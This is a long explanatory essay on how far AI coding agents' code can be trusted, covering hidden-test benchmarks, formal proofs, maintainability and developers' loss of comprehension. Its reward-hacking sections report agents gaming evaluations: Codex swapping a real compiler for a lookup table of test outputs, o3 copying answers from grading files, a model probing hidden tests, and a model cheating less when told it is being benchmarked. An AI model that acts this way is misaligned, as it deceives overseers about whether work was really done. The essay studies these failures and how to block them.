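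*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader version of the problem. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from reading a common data format to building the core of an operating system. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked combinations of features that the specification already required. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can list customers, and another that it can calculate a total. A hidden test might check that it can calculate how much each customer spent in May, which requires both features at once.

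The researchers took the share of visible tests each program passed and subtracted the share of hidden tests it passed. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Its agent had written a separate piece of code for each kind of request, and the pieces couldn't share information.

The worst case was a compiler for the language C. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked up those results instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software supervising the run kept whichever version did better on the visible tests, so it discarded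 the real compiler.

Anyone who opened that file would have noticed the table within a minute. Reading catches such blatant cheats quickly, and a team could get most of the benefit by skimming. The database would have been harder to judge because each of its pieces looked reasonable.

Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, whatever the state of the program. The gap was larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, partly because some larger programs divide easily into separate parts.

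Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. Deliberate cheating was rare, and an agent that builds a bad database without cheating has just failed at the task. A team that doesn't read the code would see the same passing tests in both cases, but cheating and failure need different remedies. When the researchers let agents see some tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, it rose by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

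### Why harder tasks bring more cheating

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested whether 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 would cheat. The models did realistic jobs, such as searching records or making a program faster, in folders that contained the kinds of shortcuts real testing systems often leave accessible. One job was to find certain entries in a large log file, which took about eight steps to do honestly. o3 instead found a file meant for the grading system that listed the answers, and copied them in two steps.

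Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with more data or tighter limits, and left the shortcuts unchanged. The honest solution now took a median of 23 steps, up from 12. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Cheated on the ordinary version | Cheated on the harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
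| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, although the increase for either Claude model alone could be due to chance. The rate most likely rose because a shortcut saves more work when the honest method is longer. Cheating also became more common at the first step whose result the model couldn't check. An honest attempt there might fail without the model detecting it, while a forged result would at least look right.

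METR's *Frontier Risk Report* found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. This share would be higher on hard tasks even if agents cheated equally often on all tasks, because they would have fewer honest successes. Suppose an agent cheats in 5 of every 100 runs and is never caught. On easy tasks, it honestly completes 90% of the other 95 runs, so about 5.5% of its apparent successes are fake (5 ÷ 90.5). On hard tasks, it honestly completes only 25% of those 95 runs, so about 17% are fake (5 ÷ 28.75).

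Thaman's figures suggest agents do cheat more often on hard tasks, so both effects probably contribute. For a team that looks only at test results, the share of successes that are fake matters more than how often the agent tries to cheat. That share is highest on the tasks agents find hardest, which are often the ones where a person would most like to trust the tests.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it estimated that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. If cheated runs had counted as successes, the estimated task length would have been more than 270 hours. In one task, the model put hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Held-out tests therefore need to be somewhere the agent's code can't reach, and keeping them out of the agent's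 working folder may not be enough.

### Newer models and better-protected tests

The best new models cheat much less. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both released in November 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. A stronger model can do more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from shortcuts, and developers also train models not to take them.

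However, the trend is uneven. In Thaman's tests, o3 was stronger than o1 and cheated more. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any earlier public model it had tested in the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, with no clear relation to how capable the model was. Training seems to matter more than ability, so a team can't assume that its next model will cheat less than the current one.

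A low rate of cheating in a test may also be misleading. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Fable 5.2 could take an obvious shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the situation as part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If newer models behave better when they recognise a test, benchmarks will underestimate how often they cheat in ordinary work.

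Asking agents to be honest seems to do little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. Asking them afterwards isn't reliable either, since according to AISI, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

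Removing the shortcuts works much better. Thaman moved the grading files out of the models' reach, protected the checking code and verified each step separately. Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. A company that relies on tests instead of reading code should probably spend some of the time it saves protecting and reading the tests. Tests are usually shorter than the program, and a mistake in them affects every later change.

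### A proof about sorting

Formal verification replaces a sample of inputs with an argument that covers all of them. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. In symbols, for all positions i and j in the output:

i < j ⇒ out[i] ≤ out[j]

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no two numbers in the output be in the wrong order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no numbers. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof of this.

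The missing condition is that the output must hold the same items as the input, each the same number of times. For every value v:

count(v, out) = count(v, in)

For the input 3, 1, 3, the two conditions give these results:

| Output | In order | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |

Only the correct answer meets both requirements. A less careful fix, such as requiring the output to be as long as the input, would still have allowed 1, 1, 1.

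An honest program might take the numbers one at a time and put each into its place in a new list. The proof that it works has three steps:

1. At the start the new list is empty, so it is in order and holds exactly the numbers taken so far, which is none.
2. If the list is in order and the program inserts the next number just before the first larger one, or at the end if there isn't one, the list stays in order and gains exactly that number.
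3. Both facts therefore remain true after every insertion, including the last one, when the list holds everything from the input.

This covers lists of any length, including the 10³⁰ that no computer could test one by one. It would also rule out a lookup table like Codex's, because a table can't hold the answer for every possible list.

The specification still leaves a few things open. It sets no time limit, so a program could try every arrangement until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. Also, if the shop sorts its orders by price, either of two orders at the same price could come first. Djinnlang, the language that requires exactly one correct output for each input, would reject a specification with this ambiguity. But it would accept one that always required an empty list, because that allows only one output.

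An agent can try to cheat at proofs too, by weakening the specification or by assuming what it should prove. Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step. These tricks are easier to block than most test cheating. A simple check can reject any proof with a gap or an unapproved assumption, and the team can keep the specification where the agent can't edit it.

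### The falling cost of proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for almost all ordinary software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof about seL4, the core of a small operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years.

Language models could write many such proofs by 2025. That year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected more than 12,000 formal specifications and tested how often models could write a program to meet a specification and prove that it did. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language that does much of the proving automatically, 44% in Verus, which works with the language Rust, and 27% in Lean.

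Zhe Ye and colleagues, also in 2025, tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean. In one attempt at each task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks but a proof for only 3.6%. It wrote a sound and complete specification for only 51%.

Models have since become much better at proofs, and by the autumn of 2026 they were writing very large computer-checked proofs in mathematics.

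The success rates from 2025 are therefore out of date, and proofs about ordinary programs have almost certainly become much easier to produce as well. Unlike mathematics, though, most software has no agreed statement of what should be proved. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's Last Theorem states, and the statement fits on one line, but nobody has an agreed statement of what an online shop should do.

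Agents have also verified a useful program. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described how Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data always gives back the original. This guarantee is valuable but, like the first sorting specification, incomplete, because a program that copied its input without making it smaller would also satisfy it. The project therefore also ran the new version through zlib's existing tests.

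### Bugs in verified software

A few weeks later the researcher Kiran Gopinathan had an agent attack the verified zlib with huge numbers of random inputs. The proved code held up well, but the agent found a crash in the part of the program that reads zip archives, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory fault in the software that Lean programs need in order to run, which could have affected other Lean programs.

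This matches earlier experience. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified systems for running a service across several computers. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the computer's files, and the rest were in the specifications and the checking tools. None was in the core method that the proofs covered. Csmith's results for CompCert were similar.

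Sometimes a proof is sound and every part works as specified, but the specification omits something. Wi-Fi devices exchange messages to agree on a secret key, and researchers had proved that this exchange kept the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could decrypt some of a device's traffic by tricking it into installing the same key a second time. The attack was consistent with the proof, which didn't cover when a device should install a key.

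On balance, these cases support the use of proofs, since the verified parts had far fewer faults than one would expect from ordinary code. They also suggest that a reader with limited time should read a verified program's specification and the surrounding unverified code, and skip the proved part.

Teams can also combine proofs with tests. Amazon's engineers did this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a program. They proved facts about a simple version of Cedar, then ran millions of random inputs through that version and the faster one that customers use, and compared the results. In 2024 they reported that they had found 4 bugs by writing the proofs and another 21 through the random tests. The proofs made the tests more useful because the engineers could trust the simple version's answer for any input.

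### Reading the specification instead

If a proof covers the code, people can read the specification instead. This saves effort only if the specification is much shorter than the program. The specification for sorting has two conditions, even if a program optimized for speed is a thousand lines long. But the main specification of the seL4 kernel was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of its C code. For software with many special cases, such as a tax calculator, the specification might save very little reading.

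A specification also has to be clear enough for people to spot mistakes in it. The programmers who judged one-line assertions recognised only about half of the wrong ones, and formal specifications are often harder to read. The owner of the online shop probably couldn't read one and would depend on a programmer or a model to translate it.

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. Take the order page that let customers see strangers' addresses. A formal rule against this might be:

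For every user u and order o: shows(u, o) ⇒ owner(o) = u

The rule means that the page shows an order to a user only if that user owns it. An agent that left out the ownership check could not prove that its code obeys the rule. However, a page that never shows anything would also obey it, just as an empty list is always sorted. Changing "only if" to "if and only if" rules out the blank page, but then the warehouse staff can't see the address for the parcel they are packing, because they don't own the order.

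A team can look for the first kind of gap with little effort by asking an agent to write the most useless program that still meets the specification. The agent would soon produce the empty list, the blank page or the zlib that doesn't compress, and people could see without reading any code that something was missing. The method is less likely to expose a forgotten group such as the warehouse staff, because a program that locks them out looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the shop works.

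Some rules are the same for nearly every program, such as never reading past the end of a block of memory. A team can prove that its code follows these rules without writing its own specification. But Wu and colleagues found that models already avoid memory flaws more often than other kinds. Models do worst where the right behaviour depends on an unstated policy, which a proof can't cover until somebody states it.

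Other requirements vary in how well they suit a proof:

| Requirement for the shop | Can a proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| A customer never pays more than the price shown | Yes |
| A discount lasts until midnight where the customer is | Yes, once somebody has chosen that midnight |
| Pages load within 200 milliseconds | Only by assuming how fast the computers and network are, so measuring is usually better |
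| The bank's payment service works as its documentation describes | No, the proof has to assume it |
| Customers understand the cancellation page | No, somebody has to ask them |

For the first two rows, a person could read a page of rules and leave checking the code to the proof checker. The payment service needs tests against the bank's actual system, because a proof that assumes the bank's documentation is correct would remain valid even if the bank changed its system and customers started paying twice.

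## Whether software that nobody understands can be maintained

A program can pass every test today and still be very hard to change next year. Naur thought a program died once nobody understood it, while many people who have stopped reading code expect agents to keep changing a program for as long as anyone needs it. Who is right depends on whether agents can still change code reliably after they have already changed it hundreds of times.

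### One price rule in three places

Suppose the online shop takes 10% off orders over £50. An agent writes this rule into the basket page. A second agent later has to show the discount in the confirmation email and writes the rule again there. A third agent builds a refund page, which has to work out how much the customer paid, and writes the rule a third time. The first two copies call the threshold `discount_minimum`, but the refund page calls it `promo_limit`.

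The owner then raises the threshold to £60. An agent searches for `discount_minimum`, updates the basket and the email, and misses the refund page. A customer who spends £55 now pays the full price. If the customer returns everything, the refund page deducts a 10% discount and pays back only £49.50. The refund page's one test uses an £80 order, which earns the discount under either threshold, so the test still passes.

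The refund page worked correctly only if the basket used the same threshold, but nothing in the code recorded that dependency. People write code like this too, but a programmer who had built all three pages might remember the refund page. An agent usually starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. The normal remedy is to write the rule once and have all three pages use it.

Agents often don't keep code well organised. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, 18 of whom also used them in their daily work. One said that agents avoid reorganising existing code, even their own, and keep adding conditions and small helper functions instead. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeb*, saw a similar problem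 when agents built web applications. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, each page often kept its own copy of the data, so data that one request added never reached pages built later.

Agents also imitate the code they find. Sun and colleagues showed that they copy existing security flaws, and Lopopolo reports that they copy untidy code in general. An agent that adds a fourth page to the shop may therefore write a fourth copy of the rule, perhaps with the old threshold.

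### What 1% per change would do

The dispute is about how the effects of successive changes accumulate. If each change leaves the code slightly harder to modify, work eventually comes to a halt. But agents can also add tests, shared functions and notes, which might make the code slightly easier to modify each time. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a system built on this second idea, in which later agents inherit working code and ways to check further revisions.

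Suppose the first change takes an hour, and each later change takes either 1% more or 1% less time than the one before:

| Changes made so far | Next change, if each takes 1% longer | Next change, if each takes 1% less |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 hours | 22 minutes |
| 300 | 20 hours | 3 minutes |

If each change to a program made the next one take 1% longer, a change would take about 20 times as long after 300 changes (1.01³⁰⁰ ≈ 19.8), compared with about a twentieth of the original time if each made the next 1% shorter (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 1% rate is only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a rate and it would be unlikely to stay constant for 300 changes.

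OpenAI's experience makes a steady 1% slowdown per change look unlikely. Lopopolo's team merged about 300 changes a month for five months, and its throughput rose. If each change had made the next one 1% slower and nothing had offset this, work would have nearly stopped within two months. Either each change slowed the work by much less than 1%, or cleanups and better tools made up for it.

### Agents that build on their own code

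In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests. One program, a tool for searching source code, had to handle only Python at first, then other languages as well, so an agent that had built everything around Python had a lot to rewrite.

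The researchers measured how far the complexity of a program had piled up in a few large functions, which they call erosion. They first gave each function f a weight:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

CC(f) is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every "if". Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions where CC is above 10. For example, a function with 30 paths and 100 lines weighs 300 (30 × √100), and two functions with 5 paths and 25 lines each weigh 25 apiece (5 × √25). Erosion is then about 86% (300 ÷ 350). Splitting the large function into pieces with at most 10 paths each would reduce erosion to zero without changing what the program does.

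Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of 473 open-source projects over their histories. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Telling agents to avoid bloated code made their initial code tidier, but for most models it didn't slow the decay.

Erosion also rose about five times as fast in agents' code as in people's, but that comparison exaggerates the difference. The agents started from nothing, so every stage changed a large part of a small program, whereas a new feature barely affects the average in a big, mature project. The two models with the least erosion, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, were among the newer ones tested, and the researchers did not test GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

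Erosion describes the structure of the code, and a badly structured program may still be easy enough for an agent to change. To find out, researchers need to give an agent the same task on two versions of a program. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did this with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The table gives the share of attempts that completed the new task and also passed all the earlier tests:

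| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs of attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| It already failed some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| It passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agents' earlier code worked, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The harm came from mistakes already in the agents' code. In one case, an agent split some text incorrectly in the first change, reused the faulty logic in the second, and failed. It completed the second change when it started from the developers' code. The shop has a similar problem, because its three copies of a rule do no damage until one of them is wrong.

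The 1.9% overstates the problem because the tests were hidden, so agents did not know which earlier features were broken, and nobody had asked them to fix those. In an ordinary project, the old tests stay with the code and fail visibly. But even when earlier failures were not counted, agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they built on their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, which is consistent with compounding, but two steps are far too few to establish it. Half of the programs had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and the two models were not among the strongest.

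*EvoWeb* followed stronger models for longer. Agents built 32 web applications, each through ten requests from an imaginary user. Claude Fable 5 did best. Averaged across strict and lenient users, it got through about 7.3 requests before the quality fell below what the user would accept. Every model in the breakdown did worst when a new feature had to work with an earlier one. Crashes also became more common as the applications grew, although Fable 5 rarely caused any. More of its failures involved wrong values, like the £49.50 refund. Nukrai and colleagues did not test human programmers on the same requests, so some of the difficulty may come from the requests themselves.

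### Messy code in larger projects

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made clean and messy versions of six programs, most with tens of thousands of lines or more, and had Claude Code attempt 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded equally often on both, but on the clean versions it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells software that flags messy code and so would benefit from evidence that mess makes agents fail.

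The effect of untidy code can be much larger in an extreme case. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) cites an informal experiment with a single 17,000-line file that agents had written. After the file was tidied up, an agent had to read 83% less text to make the same later change.

People also seem to cope with code that AI helped to write. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Different developers then each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code did not take significantly longer than the others, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly.

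This result is reassuring about AI assistants, but it is weak evidence about unread code. The experiment took place before coding agents were common, and the original developers presumably understood most of what they submitted. Each program also went through only one later change. If each change made the next one 1% harder, an experiment of this size could not detect it.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor by March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and both stayed high. The amount of duplicated code did not clearly change.

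Much of this increase came from having more code, though adopters' code was still about 9% more complex after allowing for that. Complex code also slowed later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel out the gain from Cursor, and it rose by much less. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. So decay probably explains only part of the slowdown. The tools of 2024 and early 2025 were also much weaker than today's.

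These studies seem to conflict mainly because they measured different things. Orlanski's and He's teams looked mostly at the structure of the code and found that it got worse. Pan's team and the SonarSource researchers checked whether agents could complete the next task and found that structure made little difference. Both findings can be right if agents can work with untidy code with some extra work, at least for a few changes, but nobody has shown that they still can after several hundred.

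### How long agents' code lasts

Studies of how long code survives before somebody changes it also conflict. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines in 215 open-source projects lasted at least as long as people's. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed 182 projects and found that developers replaced agents' lines about as quickly as human ones, but that agents' lines had a 49% higher rate of changes to fix defects.

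Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then analysed code from the 215 projects in 88 different ways. When they treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses for the agent Devin showed that developers changed its code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. The second approach is better because a developer who deletes a thousand-line file has made one decision, not a thousand. The higher rate of defect fixes depended on how researchers classified the reasons for each change.

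How long a line survives is a poor measure of code health, since people may leave it alone because it is good or because they are afraid to change it. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the changes to agents' code, whichever way they counted. The projects they studied still had human maintainers, so their records can't show what happens to code that nobody understands.

### Cleaning up, or handing the problem back

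At first, Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". As the code grew, this took too much time, so the team wrote "golden principles", such as using shared helper functions rather than writing new ones. Codex now regularly scans the code for places that break these principles and proposes small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and the repairs then merge automatically. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code. The product was about five months old at the time, and Lopopolo could not say how its structure would hold up over years.

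The rule about shared helpers might have prevented the three copies in the online shop. Once the copies exist, a cleanup agent has to recognise that `promo_limit` and `discount_minimum` mean the same thing. Merging the copies could also do harm, so somebody has to know why they differ before deciding whether to merge them. Customers who ordered before the change got their discount at £50, so the refund page still needs the old threshold for those orders. If the agent made everything consistent, the shop would refund some of those customers too much.

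The instruction files that agents rely on can also become outdated. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) looked at three cases of outdated lines in these files. The lines caused agents to do extra work, which did not show up in the task success rate. In all three cases, people or agents had edited the file again but left the outdated line in place.

Teams without regular cleanups often put off understanding the code because it works for now, knowingly taking on comprehension debt. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt they had to keep going.

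Some of these teams hand maintenance back to the AI. They describe a bug to an agent, have it find and fix the cause, and rerun the old tests. In a survey of 80 people who build coding agents, 53.9% rated this practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices. For keeping everything needed to regenerate the code, the share was 67.1%. The highest share, 83.8%, was for writing recurring knowledge down as instructions that agents can reuse.

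The low score reflects opinions rather than counts of bugs fixed, but it is still useful evidence because the respondents had reason to think well of agents. It also fits what Pan and colleagues found. An agent can maintain code quite well when tests reveal what is broken, but the refund page's only test would pass both before and after an agent's repair.

### Writing the code again

A team could avoid decay by never repairing old code. It would keep the specification and tests, and have agents rewrite the program whenever it needed a change, which Treude calls regeneration. According to an old law formulated by the computer scientist Meir Lehman, a program in use must keep changing until it becomes cheaper to replace. Agents have made replacement much cheaper, and a new version of the shop need not contain three copies of the same code.

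A fresh version can also lack things the old one had. Treude's example is a safeguard for retrying failed transactions, which somebody added after an incident but never documented or tested. The new version would pass every test, and customers would discover the missing safeguard the next time transactions failed.

Users may also rely on behaviour that nobody promised them. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, a programmer's blog post, cites Hyrum's Law, which says that once a program has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it. For example, a warehouse's software might work only if the shop lists its orders from oldest to newest. The post adds that old code, unlike new code, has already survived real use.

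Stored data causes a different problem, because a team can regenerate the shop's code but not its past orders. If the old program saved prices in pence and the new one reads them as pounds, a £55 order becomes a £5,500 order. Tests that start with an empty database would not catch this.

In one of two real attempts that Treude describes, agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program in another language. The team ran the same tests on the old and new versions and treated the old code, including its bugs, as the specification. It had to discard the agents' first set of tests because those tests checked nothing. The attempt shows that agents can replace a large system, but the team still had the old code to copy from and compare against.

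In the other attempt, a researcher deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from written records. All three versions passed all 37 checks, but the records took up 805 lines. More than half were test code, which a team would want anyway. The other 352 lines were still longer than the module, and somebody would have to keep them accurate, so part of the maintenance would shift from the code to the records.

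Regeneration is most promising for a part of a program that, like Stannard's parser, has a clear boundary, stores no data and comes with many recorded examples of what it should do. For anything else, a team can run the old version alongside the new one for a while, send both the same real requests and investigate every difference. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) describes a way to test the specification. A model writes a specification from the existing code, generates new code from it, and checks whether the new code has lost anything that used to work. If it has, the specification was incomplete, and the team finds out while it still has the original code.

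### A record over several years

The software factories at StrongDM and OpenAI date from mid-2025, so nobody has several years of records on a program built this way. A company could start keeping such records now by saving a copy of its program every three months. It would write about 30 ordinary change requests that make sense for every copy, such as adding a new kind of discount. The same agent, running the same model version, would attempt all 30 on each copy. Tests hidden from the agent would check that the new feature works and that everything that worked before still does.

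If the agent succeeded less often on later copies, or needed more tokens, the program would have become harder to change. The company has to use the same model on every copy for this comparison, because a better one could hide the decay. It should also run the newest model on each copy, since the program's owner mostly cares whether models improve faster than the code gets worse.

Adding features also makes a program harder to change, so the company would need the same measurements for similar programs that people still read and understand. For both kinds, it should record the time and money spent on cleanups, and each time agents failed and a person had to work out how the program behaved. The company should also replace some teams completely during the study, because Naur's claim concerns programs whose original programmers have left. AI companies often withdraw old models after a year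 or two, so the fixed model should be one that the company can download and keep.

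## What developers lose when they stop writing and reading code

Developers who leave the work to agents may lose track of a particular program, but they can fix that by studying it if they still know how to read and debug code. A programmer with that ability who joins the online shop can learn how the refund page works in an afternoon, and Goedecke relied on it when taking over systems that nobody at the company understood. Developers may also lose the ability itself, and then nobody can step in when an agent fails. Researchers have tested knowledge of particular programs fairly well. They know much less about the general ability, and most of what they know comes from studying people who were learning something new.

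### Finding bugs in one's own program

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person got three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, calculating grades and calculating invoices. They wrote one program by hand, produced another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which method so they could compare each person's results across the three methods.

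The participants didn't know that a test of their understanding would follow. Once their two programs worked, the researchers planted four bugs in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They planted five in a ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant had never seen. The participants then looked for the bugs without any outside help:

| | Written by hand | Produced with a model | Never seen before |
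|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that had no planted bug | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants searched their handwritten code 20% faster than their generated code and found 11% more of the bugs (88.5 versus 80). But they knew the generated code much better than code they hadn't seen, so writing prompts and checking the output must have taught them something. People who run a software factory do less prompting and checking, and probably know their code little better than these participants knew the unseen program.

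With only the description and their general skill, participants found two-thirds of the bugs in unseen code in about four minutes, which also suggests that people can get to know a small program quickly.

Participants took an average of 14 and a half minutes to produce a program with the model and almost 25 minutes by hand. When they had used the model, they needed only 30 seconds longer to look for bugs, but they missed about one more bug for every three programs (4 × 8.5% ≈ 0.34).

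In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to find each bug if more of their final code came straight from the model, or if they pasted more of the task description into their prompts. People who did both performed especially badly. Ten participants, including one who described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

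Each program was a single short function, and the test came in the same session, so it partly measured memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the bugs they found in handwritten programs and 34% of those they found in generated ones. The model was also weak. It was a version of Qwen3-32B that ran on the researchers' own computers with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and it never solved the grades task on the first attempt in ten trials. Users of a stronger model would have less to correct and might learn less about the code, although Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model's code might also be closer to what developers expect.

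### Students who didn't recognise their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code:

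| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is in your program? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your program? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen to the website if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users scored close to the 50% that guessing would give on the question about two pieces of code, so they could barely recognise their own programs. But they were just as good as the others at predicting the effects of a change, arguably a more useful skill. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

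All the students then added features to their games with only the limited chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent users started with better programs but understood them less.

Reading an agent's code may preserve only part of the understanding that people get from writing it. The seven agent users who sometimes accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes let changes through automatically averaged 62%. But the file-by-file group had known more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the average chatbot user. The groups are tiny, and clicking "accept" for each file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

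Two smaller studies found no clear overall difference. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students passed an average of 7.2 tests with GitHub's Copilot and 4.2 without it, but scored 48% on questions about the code with Copilot and 52% without it. The difference in question scores could easily be chance. However, everyone worked without Copilot first, so their familiarity with the application should have raised their scores in the Copilot session. Fifteen people are also too few to rule out a modest loss.

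*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 students, who scored 59% with ChatGPT and 62% without it. The researchers then sorted the students by how much they relied on AI. The eight "AI-steered" students scored 36%, about half as much as the others, and none of them completed a task without AI. This gap is less striking than it looks, because the researchers had used the comprehension results to help sort the students. Students may also have relied on AI more because they were already weak programmers.

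### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) came closer to measuring general skill in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. All but four had at least four years' experience. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

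The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The group with the assistant finished slightly faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck, since the typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors and the typical one with it ran into only one.

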